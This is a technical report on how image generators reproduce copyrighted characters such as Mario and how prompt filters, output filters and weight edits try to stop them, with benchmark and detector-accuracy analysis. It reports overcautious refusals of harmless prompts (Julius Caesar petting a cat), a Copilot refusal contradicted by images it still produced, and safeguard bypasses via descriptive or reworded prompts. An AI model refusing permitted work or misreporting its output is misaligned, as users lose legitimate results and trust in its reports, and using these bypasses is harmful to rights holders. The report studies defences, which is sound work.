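# Prompt filters versus changes to model weights for stopping image generators from reproducing copyrighted characters

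## How an image generator draws a character and where it can be stopped

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a new picture. Generators learn to do this from huge collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the public internet. These collections include many images of copyrighted characters such as Mario, Batman and Elsa, so generators can draw those characters, often very well. Rights holders object, and Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing the image company Midjourney. In August 2026 the studios were still opposing Midjourney's attempt to narrow the suit, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

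A company can try to stop its image generator from drawing Mario in two broad ways. It can put controls around the model that screen or alter prompts and check the finished pictures. Or it can change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model draws. The two methods act at different points between prompt and picture, which explains most of their strengths and weaknesses.

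### From "Mario on a beach" to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that the Stable Diffusion generators later made popular. Suppose a user types "Mario on a beach" into one of these generators.

The prompt goes first to a text encoder, a network that breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. Stable Diffusion typically uses a ready-made encoder, CLIP, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains. The vector for "Mario" also depends on the words around it. The encoder produces a table of numbers, with one row per token, before any picture exists.

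The picture begins as random noise. To save computation, the model works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers representing the picture. With eightfold compression on each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A second network, the denoiser, takes the noisy grid and the encoded text and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The program removes some of that noise and runs the denoiser again on the result. Older models commonly use fifty rounds, and some recent fast ones need only nine. After the last round, a decoder expands the grid into a picture.

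The text enters the picture through layers of the denoiser that perform cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the grid has a query (a row of Q), and each token has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V); d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores each position against each token. The softmax turns each position's scores into shares that add up to one, and the position receives the sum of the token values, each multiplied by its share. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023) with a cat and a bird in the prompt, the shares for "cat" concentrate where the cat is and those for "bird" where the bird is. In the beach picture, the shares for "Mario" should be largest on the figure and those for "beach" on the sand around it.

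Not every current generator follows this plan. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, describe a shift among open models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to a different kind of network, the transformer. These models predict a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy grid, instead of the noise itself. This difference matters little for stopping a character. GPT‑4o differs more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in the general model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* calls that model autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Such a system may have no denoising steps for a control to interrupt, but checks on the text and on the finished picture still work.

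### Guidance: how hard the text pulls

A denoiser that simply follows its own prediction gives mediocre pictures, so most diffusion generators exaggerate the influence of the text. The method is classifier-free guidance (the name sets it apart from an earlier technique that needed a separate image classifier). At each denoising step:

prediction = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional)

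- *Conditional* is the noise that the denoiser predicts when it receives the encoded prompt.
- *Unconditional* is the noise that it predicts for the same grid, at the same step, with an empty prompt.
- *Scale* is a number that the operator or user chooses.
- *Prediction* is the noise estimate that the program then uses.

The difference in the brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, a scale of 1 gives the plain conditional prediction, and anything above 1 deliberately overshoots it. If the unconditional prediction for one number in the grid is 0.20 and the conditional one is 0.24, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) used that scale in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* for the three generators they ran on their own machines.

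Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write the rule as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, which is the same rule with a scale of 1 + w. A single network can supply both predictions because training blanks out the condition at random for some examples. Guidance can improve quality considerably. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that, for one model that draws pictures by category, raising the scale from 1 to 1.5 cut FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 9.62 to 2.27. Stronger guidance also makes the pictures more alike.

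Guidance probably makes the character problem worse, because it multiplies even a slight lean towards Mario in the words of a prompt. But the same formula can also push the picture away from a character, and a negative prompt (text naming what the picture should avoid) uses it this way.

### How a red cap comes to mean Mario

The model learns to link a character's name with its look during training. The training program takes a captioned picture, compresses it, adds a random amount of noise, and runs the denoiser on the noisy grid together with the caption. It then compares the predicted noise with the added noise and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖². Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy grid at noise level t, y is the caption, τ_θ(y) is the encoded caption, ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction, and the subscript θ stands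 for the weights.

Nearly all the training pictures with "Mario" in the caption show the same moustache, red cap and blue overalls. A denoiser has a lower error on these pictures if its predictions assume those features, so training adjusts the weights in that direction. But the captions contain other words too. If "plumber" and "video game" appear together mostly in captions for pictures of Mario, training also links that pair of words to his appearance.

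He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. *AMCR* (2025) gives "Plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders pants" as another prompt that can produce him. To study where such trigger words come from, He and colleagues ranked candidate words by how often each one appeared with a character's name in various text collections, then counted how many characters the top words could produce. The top words from LAION, a large set of captioned web pictures, mostly produced more characters than those from collections of plain text. This is what one would expect if captions create the link between the words and the characters, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not retrain a model on altered captions to see whether the link went away.

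There is no reason to expect the weights to contain an entry for "Mario" that an engineer could find and delete. A prompt that describes a character's look or role without using the name can produce the same picture as a prompt that uses it.

### The points of control

There are six places to intervene, four of them on the path that each request takes and two in the making of the model.

| Point | What the operator can do there | Weights | Can the model still draw the character? |
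|---|---|---|---|
| Request text | Refuse the request (prompt filter) or substitute a more generic text (prompt rewriting) | Unchanged | Yes |
| Encoded text | Remove the part of the vectors that points to the character | Unchanged | Yes |
| Denoising steps | Steer away with a negative prompt, or abort when an early estimate shows the character | Unchanged | Yes |
| Finished picture | Withhold it (output filter) | Unchanged | Yes |
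| Weights | Edit the trained model so that it stops drawing the character (concept erasure) | Changed | Not if the edit works |
| Training data | Leave out pictures of the character before training | Different from the start | Not if the pictures are really gone |

A large commercial service tends to combine several request-time controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A monitoring model then inspects the text and any images in the request, as well as the result before the user sees it. The card covers safety rules in general. Its table of test results lists sexual content, hate, violence and several other areas but doesn't list copyrighted characters separately, so it gives no figure for how well these layers catch characters such as Mario.

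The two middle points are less familiar, and *InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, uses both. A small classifier reads the encoded prompt and estimates whether it is a request for one of five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa or SpongeBob. If so, the system weakens the components of the token vectors that align with the character's English and Chinese names. It then continues generating instead of refusing, with the aim of producing a harmless picture.

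In case that fails, a detector checks the picture halfway through. This is possible because a velocity-predicting model's output at any step gives a guess at the finished grid: guess = x + (1 − t) × v, where x is the current noisy grid, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), and v is the predicted velocity. *InGuard* shows an example with a prompt for SpongeBob at an old beige computer, in a run with steps numbered 0 to 8. By steps 2 and 3 the guess showed a recognisable scene, while the grid still looked like noise. Aborting at the chosen step saved at least half of the denoising work on the requests that the detector caught. However, the weights are unchanged, so a request that gets past the detector still produces the character.

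The basic weakness of every request-time control is that the model can still draw Mario, so the control has to work on every new prompt. But an operator can add, tune or remove one in an afternoon, without any risk to how the model draws everything else. Concept erasure edits the model's weights so that, when it works, the model can no longer draw the character, but the edit can also affect subjects that nobody meant to remove.

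Training data has to be cleaned before training, so this remedy can't be applied to a model that already exists. Grebe and colleagues also point out that unwanted material slips through even after substantial effort. Characters are even harder to remove, because Mario also appears on T-shirts, lunch boxes and birthday cakes in images whose captions may not mention him.

### Why a character is harder to catch than a copied picture

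Generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. A fairly direct remedy, in principle, is to compare each new picture with the stored originals and block close matches. This doesn't work for characters, which He and colleagues compare to general concepts that can appear in many poses, sizes and variations. Even if the training data contains no picture of Mario lying under a parasol, the generator can still draw one. The new picture won't closely match any stored picture, but viewers will still recognize Mario.

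Copyright likewise protects a character across different scenes. A US federal appeals court set out the test in a case about the Batmobile, Batman's car. As JD Supra summarises it, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character from one appearance to the next even if its look changes, and be especially distinctive, which excludes stock figures. A filter therefore has to recognise a character's identity, and someone has to decide how far that identity extends. *InGuard*'s test set treats "a round blue robot animal without ears" as a permissible lookalike of Doraemon and counts flagging it as an error, though a rights holder might well set a different limit.

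Researchers cannot measure infringement directly, so they measure recognition. Many courts ask about substantial similarity, roughly whether the new work is close enough to the protected one to count as copying. He and colleagues instead ask whether a figure is so similar to an existing character that one recognises it as that character, a narrower question that a person or a program can answer with yes or no. A yes makes infringement more likely in many jurisdictions but does not settle it. Hoag and colleagues state that their detector's result is not a legal conclusion. A recognisable figure can also lack protection. Davis Wright Tremaine (2015), a law firm, quotes the Batmobile court's caution that "[n]ot every comic book, television or motion picture character" qualifies.

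### Who can remove the filter

All of the request-time controls depend on the operator controlling the system that runs the model. In a hosted service, users reach the model only through the provider's servers, so every request passes through the provider's checks, and a user can only try to get around the prompt filter by rewording the prompt. An open-weight model is a generator whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its publisher can ship a filter with it, but the filter runs on the user's computer, and the user can delete it. Grebe and colleagues give this as the reason for editing the weights.

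In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts for characters, celebrities and logos to fourteen generators. The three open-weight models, run locally in their default form, refused none of them. All eleven hosted models refused some, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. For the hosted generators, Hoag and colleagues use "model" to mean the whole deployed system, including filters, so these figures do not compare the weights themselves. An outsider sending prompts cannot tell whether the weights behind a strict service would draw Mario as readily as an unfiltered model does.

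The same model can be used through a hosted service or downloaded. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and offer it to the public with whatever filters it adds. *InGuard* is a tool for that situation and was tested on five open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one of those models directly gets the original weights without a detector.

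## Measuring whether a character still appears

An operator who wants to keep Mario out of an image generator should build the test before choosing a control. The test needs a list of characters, prompts that name each character, prompts that describe each one without the name, several pictures per prompt, a detector that checks whether the character appears, and a set of permitted subjects that the generator must still draw. The operator can then compare the generator's results without any control to its results with each candidate control.

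### Building the test

The test list should contain the characters the operator has to protect, taken from a source such as a rights holder's catalogue or a court order. Published lists lean towards famous characters. Luxi He and colleagues chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries. Hoag and colleagues, at Sony AI, had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, propose their list of 201 characters, celebrities and logos. They acknowledge that even their "less mainstream" entries are ones this model could name, so truly obscure characters are missing.

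Each entry has nine prompts. One gives the bare name, two add a description to the name, and six describe the subject without naming it (two lists of keywords, two descriptions of about 30 words and two of about 60). Llama also generated the descriptions, and a program removed any that contained the name or a known alias. That check is necessary, but it doesn't catch inaccurate descriptions, so a person has to read them too. One of the prompts for Wonder Woman gives her "long, flowing golden hair", although her hair is black. A generator that follows this prompt may draw someone else, and the test will then wrongly count the result as a success for the control.

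Testers need to generate several pictures per prompt because each picture starts from different random noise, so the same prompt can produce Mario in one picture and not in the next. If a prompt produces Mario in 20% of pictures, a user who tries it four times has a 59% chance of getting him at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). Testers should therefore state whether they are reporting a rate per picture or per prompt.

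The permitted subjects should include some close to the protected character and some far from it. For Mario, the close ones might be a plumber at work, a man with a moustache, and a red baseball cap, and the far ones might be dogs and bridges. Some of these choices are as much legal as technical. He et al. point out that the original *Steamboat Willie* version of Mickey Mouse, which has no white gloves, is in the public domain, while the familiar gloved version was still protected when they wrote. The operator has to settle such cases before anyone can score the pictures.

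### Counting refusals and appearances

Hoag and colleagues sort every prompt by its outcome: a refusal, a picture with recognisable protected content, or a picture without it. They derive two measures from these outcomes.

Refusal rate = refused prompts / all prompts

Occurrence rate = prompts that end in a picture with recognisable protected content / all prompts

The refusal rate and the occurrence rate are both percentages of all prompts, including the refused ones. If a service refuses 200 of 1,000 prompts and 240 of the remaining 800 produce a protected character, the refusal rate is 20% and the occurrence rate is 24%, even though 30% of the accepted prompts produced a character. The published formula allows for at most one picture per prompt, but the experiment made two for each accepted prompt. Anyone reusing the measure has to choose whether to average the two results or count a prompt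 as a failure if either picture shows the character.

Counting refusals from outside a hosted service is somewhat imprecise. Hoag and colleagues used the error code that each provider's interface returned. A content-filter code does not show whether a prompt filter or an output filter caused the refusal, or whether the reason was copyright or something else, such as violence. Google's Nano Banana had no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals after checking by hand that these appeared for the kind of prompt that other services refused.

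He and colleagues count characters instead of prompts. Their measure, DETECT, takes one picture for each of the 50 characters and adds up the detections:

DETECT = Σ d(C, picture for C)

Here d is 1 if the detector finds character C in the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The DETECT score runs from 0 to 50, and lower is better. A score of 30 means the generator produced 60% of the characters.

### Why suppression needs a second score

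A service that refuses every request has an occurrence rate and a DETECT of zero, but it is useless. A high refusal rate doesn't show that a filter works either, because an imprecise filter can refuse many harmless prompts and still allow images of Mario.

He and colleagues therefore pair DETECT with a second measure, CONS, for consistency with what the user wanted. A user who asked for Mickey Mouse may still be fairly happy with some other cartoon mouse, so they write a general description of each character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, is then asked whether the figure in the generated picture is a cartoon mouse. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes", and CONS is the average over the 50 characters.

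An experiment by He and colleagues shows why both measures are needed. With correctly spelled names as prompts, the open model Playground v2.5 had a DETECT of 33 and a CONS of 0.74. When they replaced three random letters in each name, DETECT fell to 1, but CONS also fell to 0.33 because the pictures no longer showed the kind of thing the user had asked for. DETECT alone would have missed this failure. They use 0.74 and 0.33 as rough markers of high and low consistency. They also checked CONS against their own yes-or-no judgements. A picture with the requested trait had an 82% chance of scoring above a picture without it, so the measure is useful but noisy.

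CONS only covers requests for the protected characters, so it would not change if a weight edit that removes Mario left "plumber" intact but spoiled pictures of dogs. Detecting that damage requires a measure of retention, which is how well a model still draws other subjects after one has been erased. A simple way to measure it is to run the permitted prompts through the model before and after the edit, using the same starting noise, and count how often the requested subject is recognisable. If recognisable pictures of dogs fall from 95 in 100 to 80, the edit has lowered the rate for dogs by 15 percentage points. Subjects similar to Mario need separate figures from unrelated ones, since a good average can hide serious damage to everything that resembles him. For a prompt filter, the comparable figure is the refusal rate on the permitted prompts.

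### How good the detectors are

Most researchers use a vision-language model to judge whether a character still appears and check a sample of its judgments against people's, because a test with 200 characters, nine prompts per character and two pictures per prompt produces 3,600 pictures to judge for each system. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) instead uses human evaluators who have seen each character in different poses, on the grounds that vision-language models raise false alarms and numerical measures of the distance between two pictures miss some obvious cases.

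He et al. used GPT-4V to judge whether a character appeared in a picture. Six of the authors labelled 200 generated pictures, and GPT-4V matched their majority verdict on 82.5% of them. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa among the human labellers was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so some of GPT-4V's mismatches are probably on pictures that people also disagree about.

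Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. GPT-4V did best when asked whether the picture showed any copyrighted character, and which one. When the question named the character to look for, accuracy dropped to 69%. On 50 further characters, accuracy was 80% with the open question and 58.4% with the character named. Claude Sonnet and the open model LLaVA also did worse with the name in the question. Naming the character may well push the models towards "yes", though accuracy figures alone can't show that. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) focused on wording in *COPYLENS*. They collected human labels on more than 7,000 generated pictures of over 100 characters and found that existing detectors matched human judgement only to a limited extent. They gained 5 to 10% by having a language model repeatedly revise the detector's prompt.

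Accuracy does not distinguish between missed characters and false alarms. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of pictures with the character that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of pictures without the character that it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that show the character.

In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 200 pictures for each of five characters (Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario), including lookalikes that human labellers judged to be somebody else. The detectors mostly had high recall and low precision. Claude 3.5, when given no example pictures, had perfect recall on all five characters, but its precision was 42% for Spider-Man, 51% for Batman and 64% for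 Mario. Those characters actually appeared in 41%, 51% and 64% of their respective pictures. A detector that flagged every picture would get almost exactly the same scores, so Claude 3.5 barely distinguished pictures of these three characters from the rest.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-4o is listed with perfect recall and 37% precision on Batman, but the lowest precision possible with perfect recall is 51%, which would result from flagging all 200 Batman pictures. The overall pattern still looks real, and it is consistent with the explanations that Xu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o mini for its false alarms. Those explanations mentioned a similar hat, moustache and overalls for Mario, and a web-slinging pose for Spider-Man, which are features that a lookalike shares with the original.

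Hoag and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 14 newer open models, using 8,881 generated pictures and 5,928 from the web. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 71.3%. They chose it as their detector and described it as a substantial improvement on earlier models.

Those two figures are enough to calculate the separate error rates. The test set had 6,885 positives and 7,924 negatives, so an accuracy of 67.7% means about 4,783 mistakes. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + mistakes), where TP is the number of correctly flagged pictures, so TP is about 5,942 and recall is 86%. The detector missed the other 943 or so positives. The remaining 3,840 or so mistakes were false alarms, a false-positive rate of 48%. Precision was 61%, close to the 63% that GPT-4o mini averaged in Xu and colleagues' test when it had example pictures.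 The two test sets differ too much for a fair comparison, but the precision figures give little support to the claim of a substantial improvement.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra can correct for them. A detector flags some pictures rightly and others wrongly:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

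*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting raw scores for the detector's errors matters most when a filter or weight change works well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw scores overstate low true rates and understate high ones. A detector with a specificity of 70% will flag about 30% of pictures even if the character appears in none of them.

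Now apply the formula to Sony's benchmark. For described prompts, the average occurrence rate over the fourteen generators was 27–28%. Taking 27.5%, a sensitivity of 0.863 and a specificity of 0.515:

(0.275 + 0.515 − 1) / (0.863 + 0.515 − 1) = −0.210 / 0.378 ≈ −0.56

A true rate of minus 56% is impossible. Leaving out the refused prompts, which produced no pictures for the detector to classify, raises the observed rate to about 30%, but the corrected rate is still roughly minus 50%. A detector with a 48% false-positive rate should flag nearly half of all pictures even if none showed a protected character, and this one flagged far fewer. Its error rates on the benchmark must therefore have differed from those on its own test set, so the test set's error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark.

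The benchmark contains direct evidence of this. FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model that refused none of the prompts, generated images from descriptions of celebrities. The detector flagged only 1–4% of these images, depending on the type of description, so its false-positive rate on them can't have been much above 4%.

The false alarms probably stem from the labelling. Annotators recorded whether each test picture showed the one target that the search or prompt had asked for, but the detector's instructions covered any protected character, celebrity or logo. Suppose a web search for Zatanna, a lesser-known DC Comics heroine, returned a picture of Batman. The annotator would correctly mark it as negative for Zatanna, the detector would correctly flag Batman, and the scoring would count a false alarm. This could have happened often, because 78 of the 201 entries had only negative pictures. Lookalikes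 probably explain some of the other false alarms, as they did for Xu and colleagues. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require relabelling the negatives.

The table below shows how the headline figure changes with the false-positive rate, holding sensitivity at 86% and the observed rate at 29.7% of delivered pictures.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
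| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | About 0% |

The celebrity result favours the upper rows, at least for pictures of people. Hoag and colleagues also report that the detector got most of the obvious cases right in their sample galleries. The reported figure is therefore probably not far off, but an image that nearly matches a cartoon character is much harder to classify than an anonymous face, and nobody labelled the benchmark's own pictures to check the figure.

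An operator should also test the detector on a random sample of pictures from the actual test run, labeled by people. The labelers and the detector must use the same criterion. If only Mario matters, the detector should name the character in each picture, and only "Mario" should count. Qwen3-VL gave the right name for 89.6% of the single-subject pictures that it correctly flagged, so asking for names is practical.

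The labelled sample can be fairly small. One example from Lee and colleagues assumes a very large test, a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed rate of 30%. In that case, about 200 labelled items narrowed the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points. When the true rate is low, most of the labels should go to pictures without the character, because most of the uncertainty then comes from errors in estimating specificity.

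Pictures of the same character also tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem in a study of scientific paper reviews, where a judge compared pairs of review comments. It computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, together with the judge's error rates. The equivalent here is to resample whole characters. That judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. With a detector that good, an observed rate of 27.5% would correct to a plausible 29%.

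The smaller the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, the more an error in either measurement distorts the corrected rate. The denominator is 0.84 for the judge of review comments and 0.38 for Sony's detector on its test set. At 0.38, with a true rate near zero, an error of five percentage points in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 13 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse problem when comparing two systems. If the judge's error rates differ between the systems but the correction uses one shared set of rates, the result can favor the wrong system with high apparent confidence, as it did in a comparison of two language models on biology questions.

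The same thing could easily happen when comparing a generator before and after a control is added. Where the unprotected generator draws Mario, the protected one may draw a moustached man in a cap who is not quite Mario, and detectors wrongly flag these pictures. Applying the same error correction to both versions would then make the control look worse than it is. The labelled sample should include pictures from both versions, with separate error rates for each.

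### When the detector finds nothing

If a good detector finds Mario in none of 100 pictures, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 clean pictures in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cut-off for ruling a rate out. In general, no detections in n pictures rules out true rates above roughly 3/n, so getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean pictures.

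The 3% limit for 100 pictures assumes that the pictures are independent and that the detector never misses the character. If the detector catches only 86% of appearances, the limit rises to about 3.4%. The operator also learns less from 100 pictures made with five prompts than from 100 made with a different prompt each, because the five may not include the one wording that still produces the character.

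The limit also applies only to the group tested. One hundred clean pictures spread over 50 characters suggest a low average rate, but with only two pictures per character, the true rate for any one of them could still be as high as 78%. An operator responsible for blocking Elsa in particular needs a few hundred pictures from prompts about Elsa.

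## Refusing prompts that name a character

A prompt filter can stop a picture of Mario before it is generated, most simply by checking the request for the character's name. This check is easy to build, but it blocks some legitimate prompts and misses some that would reproduce the character.

### Building the check

The operator begins by listing each character's official name and aliases, because people also ask for "Spidey" or "the Caped Crusader". Hoag and colleagues compiled aliases for the 201 subjects in their benchmark by having several language models propose them and several verify them. They then reviewed the list by hand. They needed the aliases to keep names out of their described prompts, but the same method would work for a filter.

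Next, a program normalises the prompt, or puts it into a standard form, so that trivial differences don't matter. It converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and invisible characters, and treats "Spider-Man", "Spider Man" and "Spiderman" as the same name. It also replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", with Latin ones. Names in other scripts mostly need their own entries. For example, the Chinese name for Mario, 马里奥, becomes "Ma li ao" in Latin letters, which matches nothing on an English list.

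The program then searches the normalised text for each entry as a whole word or phrase, because a search for "Thor" would otherwise also find "author". Standard search algorithms can look for thousands of names in one pass through the prompt, usually in well under a millisecond.

Exact matching doesn't distinguish between different meanings of a word, though. Link is the hero of the Zelda games and one of the 50 characters on He and colleagues' list, but a prompt for "a broken link in a chain" doesn't refer to him. To tell these uses apart, an operator needs a model that evaluates the whole request. This can be a classifier, a fairly small network trained on labelled prompts, which scores each request and refuses those above a threshold. It can also be a general language model with a written policy, which can handle exceptions such as "allow the 1928 Mickey Mouse". A small classifier typically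 adds milliseconds of delay. A language model can add between a few tenths of a second and several seconds, plus a computing cost for each request.

That delay can affect what a company deploys. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a related case, in which ChatGPT rewrote prompts to make the people in pictures more varied. A second rewriting pass by GPT-4 raised the score on OpenAI's internal test from 64.0 to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without it, citing latency as one reason.

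Running the language model only on prompts that contain a listed name saves money and removes false alarms such as the broken chain, but it can't catch a name that is missing from the list. To catch those, the model has to read every prompt. Refusing a prompt offsets some of that cost, because no picture has to be generated. Google, for example, tells customers of its Imagen image models that it doesn't charge for blocked pictures, so it presumably bears the cost of pictures that it generates and then withholds.

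### What providers disclose

Few image generators refused prompts for naming a character at first. In January 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* compared six services and found that only ChatGPT refused requests for Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny by name. Bing Image Generator used the same image model, DALL·E 3, but drew all three. Microsoft said that living artists, celebrities and organisations could use a form to request limits on images associated with their names and brands. Midjourney never returned an error for a character. Adobe relied on its training data instead. It said it had licensed everything its Firefly generator was trained on, and on that basis offered to cover corporate customers' legal risk.

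In the same test, Microsoft's Copilot assistant was asked to draw Mickey Mouse smoking a cigarette. It replied that this was against its guidelines, but four pictures of Mickey smoking appeared directly below the reply. The chat model's refusal had no effect because the request still reached the image generator.

By March 2026, every hosted model that Hoag and colleagues tested refused some prompts. The test did not include Midjourney, Adobe or Meta, so it can't show whether they have changed too.

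OpenAI has published the most about its checks. In 2023 it combined refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers on users' messages, and blocklists of words. It based the blocklists on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks, and how early users behaved. On copyright, OpenAI said it refused or rewrote some requests but was "not able to anticipate all permutations that may occur".

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, describes text classifiers at the stage where the September card for Images 2.5 has a language model. The April card is more useful for judging prompt filters because it reports the prompt check's results separately. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and let the model draw them. An automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures broke the rules, and the prompt check had flagged the requests behind 529 of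 them, or 77%. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before drawing, the prompt check flagged 222 of 464, or 48%. That mode turns many bad requests into harmless ones, so the requests that still led to a forbidden picture were probably harder to spot.

These figures cover areas such as violence and sexual content, not copyrighted characters such as Mario. A name is easier to spot than a veiled request for violence, so a check for named characters could well do better. Still, the test shows that a serious company's prompt check can miss a quarter to a half of the requests it should catch, which is a good reason to check the finished picture as well.

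Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes filters for both prompts and generated images. Both include a category called "Third-party content", which the page explains only as "guardrails related to third-party content". When the filter rejects a prompt, the customer gets an error message about "sensitive words" and advice to rephrase. This advice helps people trying to get around the filter as much as those whose harmless prompts were refused.

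Google Cloud distinguishes two kinds of refusal for Gemini, Google's chatbot and model family. The model can decline, usually with a sentence of explanation, or a separate safety filter can block the prompt or the picture and return a code. The published table of codes on the Gemini page has no entry for third-party content, but Gemini has refused requests for characters on the grounds that they were third-party content.

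### Google and the Disney characters

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a legal demand to stop copying and displaying its characters. According to Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*, Gemini still produced Disney characters on 13 and 23 December, but by February 2026 it refused both explicit and subtle requests for them, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". It still drew Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal.

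Google Gemini blocked some Disney characters but not all of them, although TechRadar described the supply as "cut off entirely". In *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, Haughton got refusals for Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana, but requests for Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney parks went through. Nobody outside Google seems to know why. The earliest Mickey and Minnie cartoons are in the public domain in the United States, which might explain those two, but Donald Duck first appeared in 1934 and is still protected. A list of blocked Disney characters is unlikely to have omitted Mickey Mouse by accident, so the filter may also have depended on the rest of the request.

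### Refusing harmless requests

In September 2023, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar", including "Julius Caesar petting a cat", but the prompt "Caesar" produced pictures of a Roman leader. Bing also refused "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Aurelius". It accepted Caligula, Nero, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler, so a ban on violent rulers can't explain the pattern.

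The filter appeared to match full names exactly, although Microsoft didn't confirm this. A spokesperson said only that the company was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that seemed harmless but could cause harm. The filter was both too strict and too lax, since it refused a harmless cat picture but allowed the same man under a shorter name.

Names that many people share cause similar problems. In a forum post titled *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reports that Google's system refused a close-up of "John Smith" and returned error code 29310472, which Google lists for celebrities in prompts. ChatGPT users have also complained about refusals of a stained-glass rose. In *Why won't ChatGPT draw a stained glass rose?*, one user suggests that Rose might be a Disney character's name. This is an untested guess, but a filter list containing common words would produce this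 kind of mistake.

OpenAI's cards and Google's pages give no rate of wrongful refusals for character names. Even a low rate can matter, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are for a protected character, and that the classifier catches 95 of them but also refuses 2% of the rest. It then refuses 198 harmless requests, which make up about two-thirds of all refusals. The operator can reduce these mistakes by raising the classifier's threshold, but this lets through more requests for protected characters.

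### Letting named characters through

A filter fails most simply when its list lacks a character's name or alias. Hoag and colleagues found that services refused prompts about the more popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about the less popular ones, a modest difference given that one would expect the lists to omit obscure characters most often. This average combines characters with celebrities and logos, and named prompts with described ones, so it is only a rough guide to how complete the providers' lists are. Adding words around a listed name does not seem to help much in getting a prompt past the filter. At the three strictest services, which refused about 80% of bare named prompts, adding a 60-word description did not lower the refusal rate.

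Other services have been less consistent. For *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Generate Copyrighted Characters on ChatGPT*, a late 2025 article on the news site Futurism, Landymore asked ChatGPT for "a cartoon image of Snoopy". ChatGPT replied that it could not create copyrighted characters and offered a beagle inspired by Snoopy instead. Landymore then asked for a cartoon image of Snoopy "in his original style", and ChatGPT drew him. Similar wording produced Garfield, Betty Boop, Peter Griffin and several others, and ChatGPT sometimes drew SpongeBob without any special wording.

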